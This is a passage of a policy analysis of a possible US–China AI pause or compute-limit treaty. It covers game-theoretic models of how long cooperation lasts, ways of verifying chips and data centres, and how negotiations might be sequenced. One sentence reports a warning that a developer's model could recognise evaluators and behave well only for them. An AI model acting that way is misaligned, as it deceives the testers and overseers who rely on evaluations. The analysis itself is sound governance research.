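An open race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. They begin to prefer racing at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.9 months. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, has proposed a verified pause of five years, more than three times as long as those 18.9 months.

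Halving the unit cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. By then less than five months of the three-year pause remain, and the scheduled restart would come before a new breakout could succeed. Slow responses shorten cooperation, because each month a country needs to restart its own programme leaves it one month less to counter a breakout. A one-month delay brings the end of cooperation forward to month 14.8, and a two-month delay to month 10.9.

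The agreement could also require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors could check that along with the pause. Gan's simulations suggest this would cut the risk of catastrophe during a three-year pause by about a third. In the example, a cut that size makes cooperation more valuable and extends it to month 25.5.

The growth rate of compute has one of the largest effects on how long cooperation lasts. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If the parties stopped adding compute, the window would not shrink. This is a strong reason to combine a pause with a limit on new chips, although the parties would then have to monitor the chips as well.

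The response window is also shorter when the rivals are more alike. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, and neither side would buy that much at a unit cost of 27. So the American export controls that Beijing objects to probably lengthen the window.

A small lead makes it even harder for an agreement to work. Gan calculates that if the follower had a quarter of the leader's compute and gained nothing from diffusion, the leader would have to be at least 4.9 months ahead for an agreement to work at the start. Raschka estimates that China is about three months behind, which is less than that. But his estimate covers only public models, and China may have well under a quarter of American compute, so the shorter lag does not rule out an agreement. This means an estimate of China's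 compute could matter as much as an estimate of its intentions.

China also needs time to respond to an American breakout. Gan keeps China's response window at 12 months throughout, which is generous because American compute would be growing too. If 12 months of secret full-speed progress were enough to make an American breakout decisive, China's window would shrink faster than America's, and cooperation would end at month 12.4.

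### A more tempted government

The value of a successful breakout, T, is the hardest figure to know, because it depends on what a few leaders believe AI can do for them. Changing only China's T in Gan's formula gives very different answers.

| China's value for a successful breakout (T) | Chance of timely detection needed | Findings per month needed at the start | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
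| 2.8 | 17% | 0.015 | Month 31.8, when a breakout would come too late |
| 3.2 (Gan's value) | 32% | 0.032 | Month 18.9 |
| 3.6 | 42% | 0.046 | About month 7 |
| 4.0 | 50% | 0.058 | It never starts |
| 5.0 | 63% | 0.082 | It never starts |

An agreement stops being workable under these conditions once T, the value a government places on success, passes about 3.9. A government that valued success only a quarter more than Gan assumes would be over that threshold. An American official who thinks T is 3.2 would therefore give the opposite advice from one who thinks it is 4.0, and satellite images and inspections would not show which official was right.

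Beijing would also be more tempted to cheat if it expected to do badly otherwise. If China expected to end up with 45% of strategic control instead of 50%, both in a race and under the agreement, cooperation would end at month 10.8.

The same simulations give a reason to think that T is lower than Gan's figure. Suppose China cheated from the first day and the United States waited the full three years. China would overtake the frozen frontier, but the United States would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because its research is so much faster. A breakout would then be worthwhile only if China could use its temporary lead, for hacking or in a war, before the United States overtook it again.

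A simpler calculation is just as sensitive to the value of winning. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of losing a race at zero. Cheating pays if

value of winning × chance of no catastrophe × chance that the first to cheat wins > 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a government needs better than a 74% chance of winning before cheating makes sense. If winning is worth twice as much, a 56% chance is enough. These figures treat defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie note makes their agreement look somewhat more stable than it would be.

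### False alarms and disputed findings

Gan assumes that every finding is true and that both governments see it, but real evidence is often disputed. More than six years later, experts still can't say whether the seismic event of 22 June 2020 was a nuclear test. Even a few months of argument over whether a data centre was breaking the rules could use up most of the time available to respond.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a false alarm will end the pause, whether or not anyone is cheating. This lowers the value of complying and of cheating by the same proportion, so deterrence takes no more monitoring than before. But the pause is worth less to both countries, so the most monitoring they will accept drops from 0.056 to 0.050 findings per month. Cooperation would end at about month 16 instead of month 18.9.

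### Whether the other side would restart

Deterrence works only if China believes that the United States would restart development if it discovered cheating. In Gan's example it would, because an open race is worth 1.0 to the country that discovers the cheating and waiting is worth 0.6. The result changes if a race is too dangerous. Gan also ran the model with the risks from the underlying AI scenario, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At those odds, a government would rather let its rival win than race, so its threat to restart would not be believable and no amount of monitoring would deter a breakout. Safety research during the pause eventually makes a race safe enough for the threat to be believable, and cooperation works from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

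A government may also fail to respond for ordinary political reasons, as Washington did when China missed its Phase One purchase targets. If China expected a response to only half of all timely findings, the chance of detection would have to double to about 64% to deter a violation. That would take 0.084 findings per month, well above the ceiling. Even at the ceiling, which is as much monitoring as both sides would pay for, deterrence would require China to expect a response to about two in three timely findings.

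Gan also assumes that restarting on the last day of the window works as well as restarting on the first. But a late restart would leave the honest country further behind and the cheating country better off, so deterrence would probably take more monitoring than the formula gives.

### What inspection gives away

The unit cost of 27 covers resources such as staff and equipment, but not the harm from military and commercial secrets that inspectors might learn. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that the risk of exposing such information is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security, and often no arrangement meets both conditions.

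With this cost added to Gan's model, a government that valued the secrets exposed by each unit of monitoring at 20 would face a total cost of 47, and the agreement would fail on the first day. China has generally been more secretive than America about its weapons, so its total cost may be higher, and the country with the higher cost sets the limit for both.

Better technology may not remove the difficulty. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, AI tools that are better at spotting violations are also better at inferring other things from the same data. Better tools could therefore reduce the number of inspections needed but make each one a greater security risk.

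### When neither side knows what the other wants

In Gan's model, each government knows the other's values. In reality, neither can rule out that its rival will never stop developing AI, whatever it has signed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this problem for two competing companies in *Racing to Ruin*, and suggest that their model may also apply to the United States and China. Each company can permanently stop developing AI, but its rival learns of this only after a random delay. Each also fears that the other may never stop.

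If trust between two companies is very low, both race until disaster strikes. If it is high, both will very probably stop. At levels of trust in between, faster monitoring can do harm. Companies that had planned to stop on the same date may each prefer to continue until they see the other stop, because quick confirmation means they lose little by waiting. In one worked example, faster detection first makes the plan to stop together fail. Detection then has to become about four times faster still before cooperation is possible again, because only then can one company stop first and count on the other to follow promptly. The effect appears only over a limited range of trust, but Washington and Beijing could well be in that range.

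### A model without a price on monitoring

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same two economists, provides a check on Gan's results. In its model, two developers choose their speed at every moment instead of pausing completely. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can at full speed. There is no risk of a disaster that ruins both developers as long as the most advanced AI stays within what is known to be safe. Beyond that point, the risk may rise as AI gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

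In this model, monitoring is free and always detects cheating, but only after a fixed delay, because each developer sees the other's internal AI models only when the other deploys them. A developer that cheats can build a lead during the delay. For instance, if safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed of AI, a six-month delay gives the cheater a lead equal to three months of full-speed work.

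How much a delay in detecting violations matters depends on how dangerous it is to race. When the risk is low, no amount of transparency will make the developers hold back. When it is intermediate, they can hold back only if the delay is below a certain limit. When it is high enough, they can hold back regardless of the delay, because racing ahead would be too dangerous even for the developer that cheats.

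Great danger therefore helps cooperation in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, whereas in Gan's scenario it can undermine the threat to restart, mainly because they make different assumptions about risk. Fudenberg and Koh assume that risk depends only on the most advanced model, so a developer that falls behind adds no danger by racing to catch up. Gan assumes that a race between two countries is riskier than one country advancing alone. Gan's assumption seems more realistic for accidents in which developers lose control of a model, since two projects create two chances of failure. But Fudenberg and Koh better capture that leaders would have little reason to start a secret project if they believed it would probably destroy their own country.

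In both models, restraint is never the only possible result when detection is delayed. If each side expects the other to race, both do best by racing, even after they have signed an agreement and paid for inspectors. Monitoring can assure a government that it will probably learn of a violation in time, but it gives that government no reason to hold back if it already believes its rival is cheating.

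## Choosing obligations whose breach can be detected

How much governments learn from monitoring depends heavily on what an agreement forbids. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Moscow offered three. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and that neither came from a scientist. The two governments never agreed on a number. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect without on-site inspections, but did not ban underground tests.

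Negotiators who doubt China's good faith could choose AI obligations in the same way. McGuire thinks this would be pointless because any AI agreement with China "would be impossible to verify", but he doesn't explain why. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, offers a reason: a research programme that obeys the rules looks the same as one that breaks them, and AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage.

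Three technical reports are more hopeful, though none describes a system that governments could use today. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, conclude that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate how long each verification tool would take to build. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research but is unsure how well they would work. Scher and Thiergart wrote their report for MIRI, which wants a halt to the AI race and so has a reason to hope that verification is feasible.

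According to Baker and colleagues, monitors have to establish four things: that the declared uses of AI chips happened, that those uses followed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared data centres. A government that wanted to cheat would target the weakest check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that this is the search for undeclared data centres.

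### Counting chips

Under most proposals, each government would first declare how many AI chips it has, where they are and who owns them. Inspectors would visit the sites, check the identity of a random sample of chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. They would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so this is easier than searching for data centres later.

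Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If some share of the declared chips is missing, then

chance that a sample looks complete = (1 − share missing)^(number of chips checked)

If 5% of the declared chips were missing, a random sample of 60 from the list would include at least one missing chip more than 95% of the time. But sampling from the list cannot detect chips that a government left off it.

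Production and sales records can reduce that problem. The research group Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, company disclosures and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company, but had located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. It attributed another 1.12 million chips to China as a whole. They expect that further tracing would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for worldwide. A tenth of those would fill a very large secret data centre.

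Mismatched records can also reveal a violation. US officials noticed that the number of chips imported by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, did not match the size of its disclosed data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. The Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist in November 2026, as Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. The department's notice cited a "significant risk" that the listed companies would divert chips, rather than proof that they had, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The blacklisting came about a year after the discrepancy became public, which is as long as the entire response window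 in Gan's model of an AI pause.

### Looking for hidden data centres

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so analysts search satellite images for cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to run 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling unit as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure is based on one open-source study, whose software recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller sites.

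Electricity records are of limited help in identifying data centres, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load day and night. And in China, state-owned grid companies own the records.

These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest of these would be difficult to conceal. How much this matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit:

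time to exceed the limit = limit ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

The table applies this to limits in published treaty proposals, assuming that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak.

| Limit on one training run (operations) | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 1 month | 3 days |
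| 10^27 | 8 years | 10 months |

Monitors who could find only the larger sites could still police the highest limit on training compute quite well, but not the lowest, because a training run that broke it would be over before anyone had looked at images of the site. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a limit meant to prevent a particular danger has to come down over time, which makes it harder to police. Hidden sites could also split one training run between them, which is another reason to track chips as well as buildings.

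### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who know where the chips are must also find out what the chips are computing. They could avoid this by requiring the owner to switch the chips off, then checking that they stay off. This is reliable but very expensive, because the same chips run services that people use every day.

Scher and Thiergart see promise in restricting the connections between chips. To train a large model, thousands of chips must exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a chatbot can answer questions with far fewer chips and much less traffic. Inspectors could have the owner divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The groups could serve a text chatbot but could not efficiently train a frontier model together. Inspectors would check the cables and cameras without seeing any code. However,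 the slow links would hamper video services, and new training methods might get around them.

A more precise check is to repeat some of the work. The developer would keep a record of what its chips did, and inspectors would rerun random segments on computers both sides trust. If the results matched, the record would probably be true. Power meters could then show whether the chips used more electricity than the recorded work required. Researchers have not yet found a way to catch every kind of faked record, and the measurements are too rough to reveal small amounts of undeclared work.

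Inspectors could also attach devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. The most powerful versions would require manufacturers to redesign some of the equipment around the chips.

In principle, the chips themselves could keep a signed record of everything they run, which would leave the least room for error. But a state with physical access to its own chips could probably defeat today's security features. Baker and colleagues cite Intel, which counted 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and a competitor's security technology. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

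Scher and Thiergart's estimates show how unevenly prepared the tools are.

| Tool | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Under 1 year | Owners can leave chips out |
| Inspectors counting chips | Under 1 year | The host must let them in |
| Satellite images | Under 1 year | They miss small or disguised sites |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre entrances | Under 2 years | Inspectors need permanent access |
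| Chips that report their location | 2–4 years | A state might make a chip report a false location |
| Secure device beside each chip | 1–2 years to develop, about 1 more to install | Both sides must trust the device |
| Security built into new chips | At least 2 years, then over a year to replace old chips | Older chips lack it |

The estimates date from 2024, and the work has hardly begun. In June 2026 Scher still listed checks on chip use among the tools that need significant research. Governments that wanted an agreement next year would have to rely mainly on inspectors, satellites and people willing to talk.

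### People who might talk

A large AI project has many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. Neither number is likely to include everyone who built and maintained the data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests that inspectors interview cooling technicians and equipment sellers as well as researchers.

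Baker and colleagues propose showing employees some of their employer's confidential declarations and having them meet inspectors regularly in person. An employee could then tell an inspector that a declaration was false without revealing technical secrets. Paying whistleblowers may also help. Scher cites an American programme that gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

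Informants have exposed some of the most serious violations of past treaties. An exiled Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and Wasil and colleagues describe how international inspectors then confirmed the breach. But relying on informants works less well when a project needs few people, and secret AI projects will need fewer human researchers as AI systems take over more of the research.

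### Obstacles in China

The detection tools that will be ready soonest depend most on people speaking freely, which is dangerous under China's political system. An engineer who reported a secret military project would risk far more than the reprimand Wuhan police gave Li Wenliang, and relatives who stayed behind might suffer too. Foreign intelligence agencies have also had trouble protecting their sources in China. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Chinese authorities had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA informants between 2010 and 2012. Meetings with inspectors would help only if Beijing let them be truly private.

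Chips made in China don't appear in foreign companies' sales records, but that doesn't make them invisible. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts for its computers. The estimate draws on satellite images of the site, company disclosures and data on Huawei's chips. It implies that Chinese chips need about twice as much power as H100s for the same work:

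170 megawatts ÷ 81,000 = about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent

A 10-megawatt site full of these chips would have the computing power of only about 5,000 H100s, so satellites should be able to detect smaller amounts of computing power when the chips are Chinese-made than when they are American-made. However, Huawei wasn't hiding this site, and outsiders know much less about the rest of the country. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map based on Epoch AI's data, shows 86 verified AI data centres, only three of them Chinese, and attributes the low Chinese count to a lack of open sources.

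Monitors could also estimate how many chips China can make. Huawei's main constraint is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips require. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia. This sets only an upper limit on production, and that limit is high enough to allow for many secret data centres. An actual count would require inspectors inside Chinese chip factories, which China would resist because American inspectors might learn how its engineers had worked around American export controls.

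Smuggled chips are harder to count, since everyone who handles them wants to avoid records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, used Chinese government records to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought in about half a year. It also used trade data to find 50 diverted shipments over three years, worth about $13.4 million, which would be around 450 chips at $30,000 each. The Center for a New American Security's middle estimate for 2024 alone was 140,000 smuggled chips. Public records can therefore reveal smuggling routes but only a tiny fraction of the smuggled chips.

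Computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is easier to monitor, because the chips sit in countries such as Malaysia, where inspectors would not need Beijing's permission. An agreement could require cloud companies and their host governments to report any customer who used more than a set amount. Baker and colleagues point out that this would also help assign blame, because a host that promptly reported a violation would probably not be part of it. But every country with large data centres would have to take part, or customers could move to one that had stayed out.

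### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Even if Beijing meant to comply, it would have reason to keep inspectors out. Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's argument about arms control to AI. A missile silo is easy to identify from above and has one purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so an inspector has to look closely and may learn a company's secrets. Like a silo, an AI data centre is easy to see, but the same chips may serve a chatbot in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. An inspector who checked for banned training could also learn how quickly China could mobilise its computing power and which sites its armed forces use.

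The United States has the same worry. Wasil and colleagues report that it rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect companies' proprietary information. American AI companies are ahead of Chinese ones, so they have more technical secrets to lose.

Engineers have proposed ways to let inspectors learn only whether a rule was broken. In one design, the inspecting country supplies and guards a small set of computers, so it can trust the results. The inspected country controls the room around them, so it can ensure that only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" gets out. A related technique, confidential computing, uses chip features to keep both the model and the test questions secret during the test. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic, an American company. That friendly trial shows that the idea can work, but not that it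 would withstand Chinese or American intelligence services.

Daley thinks some leakage is unavoidable, because inspectors could store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. The inspected country would fear this and share less, which would leave more doubt about its compliance and lead to demands for more access. An obligation that outsiders can check without entering a building avoids this cycle.

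### Testing the claim that nothing can be verified

McGuire's claim is wrong for some of the obligations under discussion and close to right for others.

China could break a rule on reporting accidents by staying silent. If one of its AI systems damaged hospitals abroad, the victims would know within days that something had happened, although tracing the cause could take months. Other countries would probably learn of an accident confined to a Chinese laboratory only through a leak. A rule limited to harm in other countries would therefore be much easier to check than one covering every near miss, and neither would require inspections. But the narrower rule would give less warning.

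McGuire is right about human control of weapons. Other countries might learn of a breach only during a war, if at all. Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of chips for months, while a program that picks targets may need very few chips. No nuclear power would let a rival read the software that controls its weapons. Yet McGuire calls the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons "sensible and important". He evidently accepts that a promise nobody can verify may be worth having when neither side wants to break it.

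A ban on publishing dangerous models would be easy to check. When a company publishes a model's weights, foreign experts can download and test it the same day, and no inspector has to visit China. But nobody can recall the copies, so quick detection could deter a government from allowing the next release without undoing the first. A duty to protect unpublished models from thieves is much harder to check, because poor security may go unnoticed until somebody misuses a stolen model. Inspectors who examined a company's defences would also learn how to get past them.

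Outsiders can test a product as soon as it is released, so they could often tell if a developer had ignored an obvious danger. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and make its model behave well for them. Outsiders also learn nothing from public products about models that a company or army keeps for itself. To check those, inspectors would need to know that they had been given the right model, and they would need good tests. Scher and Thiergart consider the science of such tests immature. For now, outsiders can therefore only partly verify compliance with testing rules, and only for models that the public can use.

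Limits on computing power are the most important case, because they would hold China back and breaking them would leave physical evidence. Inspectors with access to declared sites could probably detect a breach that required 100,000 chips running for many months, but they could not be sure of finding a well-hidden site with 10,000. R Street is right that permitted and forbidden research can look alike, but negotiators can write a rule that depends less on telling them apart. Daley considers an agreement under which each country must declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. Any undeclared run above that size would then be a breach, whatever its purpose. Computing power would serve roughly the same role as tonnage in naval treaties, though tonnage was an imperfect measure and navies understated it.

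The timing matters as much as the size. If monitors discover a training run only after the model is finished, the violator can copy the model and has little reason to give it up. Periodic inspections might come too late, so large declared sites would need continuous monitoring. As a precedent, the first START treaty let American and Soviet inspectors keep a permanent watch on certain missile plants and search vehicles leaving them. Chips are much smaller than missiles, so the searches would have to be more thorough. For undeclared sites, a right to inspect at short notice would help. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right and doesn't let the inspected country refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever used it.

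A pause would ban both large training runs and research. Monitors could partly enforce the first ban by looking for large runs, as they would under a compute limit, but they could not enforce the second. Scher cites a study which found that developers had made about half of the improvements behind two leading models using the computing power of fewer than eight H100s, and he knows of no method that could find all such small clusters. Some ideas can be shown to work only at large scale, and inspectors could review the code on declared clusters for unfamiliar methods. This would make it harder for a secret research team to use its discoveries on the country's biggest machines, but it would not stop the team from using them at a hidden site.

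McGuire's claim therefore holds for a ban on all frontier research, and for now it nearly holds for a full pause, since governments have not built most of the tools. McGuire is too pessimistic about limits on very large training runs, provided that China lets inspectors in. If China refused, Washington would find out before giving anything up.

The table lists the obligations by how easily a breach can be detected, starting with the easiest. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, and they assume that inspectors can visit declared sites. An agreement can rely on the obligations in the first few rows even if China's good faith is in doubt. A government should accept an obligation from the lower rows only if an undetected breach would do little harm or China would have little reason to commit one.

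| Obligation | Chance of detecting a breach | Likely delay | Harm if a breach goes undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not publish the weights of hazardous models | Very high | Hours to days | Severe, but few breaches would go undetected |
| Report accidents that harm other countries | Fairly high | Days to months | Moderate: others lose time to respond |
| Declare or limit training runs that need 100,000 chips or more | Fairly high | Weeks to months | Very high: a possible breakout |
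| Test models before public release | Medium | Days to months after release | Moderate to high |
| Limit training runs that need 10,000 to 100,000 chips | Medium, low if well hidden | Months, or too late | High, and rising as methods improve |
| Protect unpublished models from theft | Low | Often only after misuse | Severe if terrorists obtain one |
| Report accidents inside laboratories | Low | Until somebody leaks | Moderate: others miss a warning |
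| Stop small-scale frontier research | Very low | Possibly never | Small for one experiment, high over several years |
| Keep humans in control of weapons decisions | Almost none | Possibly not until a war | Extreme for nuclear weapons, though the temptation is small |

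## Negotiating entry terms, responses to violations and exit

An agreement needs more than a rule that outsiders can check. Someone also has to persuade China to accept the rule, decide what counts as a breach and respond to breaches in time. An American negotiator first has to decide whether to start talks now.

### Whether to negotiate now

McGuire sees three ways for Washington to change Beijing's incentives. It could loosen export controls, let China catch up and hope it then behaves well. It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change minds in Beijing. Or it could close the loopholes in its controls that let Chinese companies buy American chips, smuggle them, rent them abroad and make their own with American equipment. McGuire favours the third. Until tighter controls have widened the American lead, he would talk to China only about safety, not chips. Anthropic, which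 competes with Chinese developers, also expects safety talks to be most likely to succeed once the United States has secured its advantage in compute.

Gan's model supports part of this plan, because slowing the follower gives the leader more time to respond to a breakout. But China can retaliate, as it did with its rare earth controls in 2025, and the pressure would have to continue for years despite such threats. Meanwhile, American companies would keep building more dangerous systems, with no agreed limits on either side.

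The R Street Institute supports talking to China but opposes signing anything that limits AI. It welcomes a crisis channel, but it worries that the Treasury officials leading the American side will accept technical commitments because they look good after a summit. It cites Japan, which left the naval treaty system and built warships freely while its former partners had planned their fleets around the limits, and the Soviet Union, which stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and cheated in secret.

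Neither case shows that signing is always a mistake. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and remained bound until the end of 1936, so its rivals had two years' warning. In 1938 the United States, Britain and France used an escape clause in a newer treaty to raise their limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The Soviet programme shows the danger of agreeing to limits without inspections. R Street also overlooks that, without an agreement, China has no duty to declare its data centres or admit inspectors, so Washington would know less about a secret Chinese project than it would under a treaty.

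Others want the two governments to discuss limits soon. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for them to do so in September's talks. As long as the gap in capability is small, equal limits would burden the two countries about equally, and inspectors would have fewer chips to trace now than in two years. But close rivals have less time to catch a cheat. Gan calculates that an agreement between countries of equal capability can hold only if a secret project would need a lead of about seven months to be decisive. Limits signed now would also take effect before most of the monitoring tools exist.

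These arguments all concern limits on development. They are not reasons to delay work on incident reports or inspection methods, which would not reduce either country's capabilities. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* advised low expectations for the September summit but still recommended that the leaders start building channels for later use.

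That preparation takes years, and a crisis may not allow that much time. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* expects a president to make the main decisions in an emergency, with no technical agency that understands how to verify limits on compute. Washington can keep its export controls during the preparation, so it would give up none of the leverage McGuire wants.

### What each side would get

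A freeze applies the same terms to both countries but leaves China second. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect Beijing to refuse any slowdown that makes second place permanent. They propose that Washington threaten to hold back China's progress, then drop the threat in exchange for a slowdown by both countries. McGuire also wants pressure but would keep export controls out of the talks.

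Beijing would probably find a common ceiling on AI development easier to accept, because China could legally close the gap with the United States. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, better known as Plan A, is a scenario in which the two governments set such a ceiling and raise it together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains that an enforced tie would suit China because it would otherwise be losing. The main drawback for Washington is giving up its lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, list this loss among the treaty's drawbacks.

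Washington could also offer computing power, preferably in a form it can withdraw, such as rented time on chips in Malaysia. The operator can end that access after a breach by closing the account, whereas chips shipped to China would keep working. McGuire would object that both kinds of access help China catch up. That objection is serious while nothing limits what Chinese companies may train, but much weaker under a common limit.

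Beijing will also want assurances about American conduct. Washington could promise not to tighten chip controls as long as inspectors confirm China's compliance. An act of Congress that limited American developers would be more convincing than a president's statement, because a new president could not cancel it alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines such a law for domestic reasons. The law would place independent evaluators inside American companies, and China might eventually accept some of their findings as evidence.

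The length of the agreement affects the bargaining over its other terms. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that a long-lasting agreement is easier to enforce but harder to reach. A government that expects many more years of benefits has more to lose by cheating. It also has more reason to hold out for better terms, because it will live with them for longer.

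A small example shows both effects. If cheating brings a single gain of 3, and each further year of the agreement is worth 1 more than a race, cheating pays when two years remain but not when five do. Now let the two sides disagree over a term worth 0.5 a year to whoever wins it, while each year without an agreement costs 1:

longest delay worth accepting = yearly value of the better term × years the agreement lasts ÷ yearly cost of delay

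A government sure of winning would hold out for up to one year over a two-year agreement, but for up to five years over a ten-year one.

The enforcement half of Fearon's argument is weaker for AI. If compute keeps growing during a pause, there is less and less time to respond to a violation, so a long pause becomes harder to enforce every month. That favours a fairly short first agreement that both sides can renew.

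### Small steps before limits

The two sides can learn about each other before either takes much risk. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* cites this Joint Verification Experiment as an inspiration for work on AI. The two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests in 1974, but they brought it into force only in 1990, after agreeing on better ways to check compliance.

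A sequence for AI could run as follows. The dates are illustrative, and either government could stop after any step.

1. Incident channel, months 0 to 6. The governments define an incident as serious harm that one country's AI system causes in the other, and they promise to report one within 48 hours. Unannounced drills would show whether officials pass bad news upwards quickly, which Chinese officials failed to do in the first weeks of COVID-19.

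2. Joint trial, months 6 to 12. Each country opens one civilian data centre, and the other's inspectors try out ways of counting chips and metering power. Each government would choose a site with few secrets.

3. Compute declarations, months 12 to 18. Each country lists its data centres above 10 megawatts and the chips in them, and the other checks the list against its own intelligence.

4. A high limit, from month 18. The parties cap training runs at a level that only very large sites could exceed, and inspectors watch those sites continuously.

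5. Tighter limits, from about month 36. The parties lower the cap or agree on a pause, but only if inspectors can by then find smaller sites.

The declarations are the first real test of honesty. If China left out 10% of its sites at random, and American intelligence already knew of 20 sites, then

chance that at least one known site is missing = 1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

China would be more likely to leave out sites that it believed nobody had found, so a list with no known omissions is weaker evidence than this figure suggests. But China can't be sure which sites others have missed.

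A patient government could also comply with the early steps, which demand little of it, in order to cheat at a later one. The early steps mainly expose a government that can't keep its promises or won't give up any secrecy at all. After that, deterring cheating depends on the monitoring.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that Washington begin even earlier, with domestic regulation that it later expands into an international agreement. Slower American progress would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from. However, Gan finds that some domestic rules lower the risk from American AI while raising the risk for the world. These rules slow the leader late in the process, when AI is most dangerous, which lets a racing rival catch up.

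### Who decides that a breach has occurred

China would probably reject an outside panel's ruling on a matter of national security, and the United States might do the same. The agreement could therefore have a joint technical commission collect the data and report what it found, and let each government decide whether the other had broken the rules. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a body of this kind, the Standing Consultative Commission, in 1972 and settled several disputes there in private. A commission with equal numbers from each side can deadlock, so specialists from other countries should be able to issue a technical report without a vote.

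The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* goes further and proposes that a body broader than any single coalition certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them. Such a body would have more legitimacy in the rest of the world. But neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let it give orders to their leading companies.

Even with good sensors, the parties can disagree about what the readings show. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that they must also trust the rules for classifying what inspectors see and the standards of evidence. Negotiators can settle some of this in advance by listing the readings that allow a government to demand an explanation, setting a deadline for the answer, and making refusal of an inspection a breach in itself.

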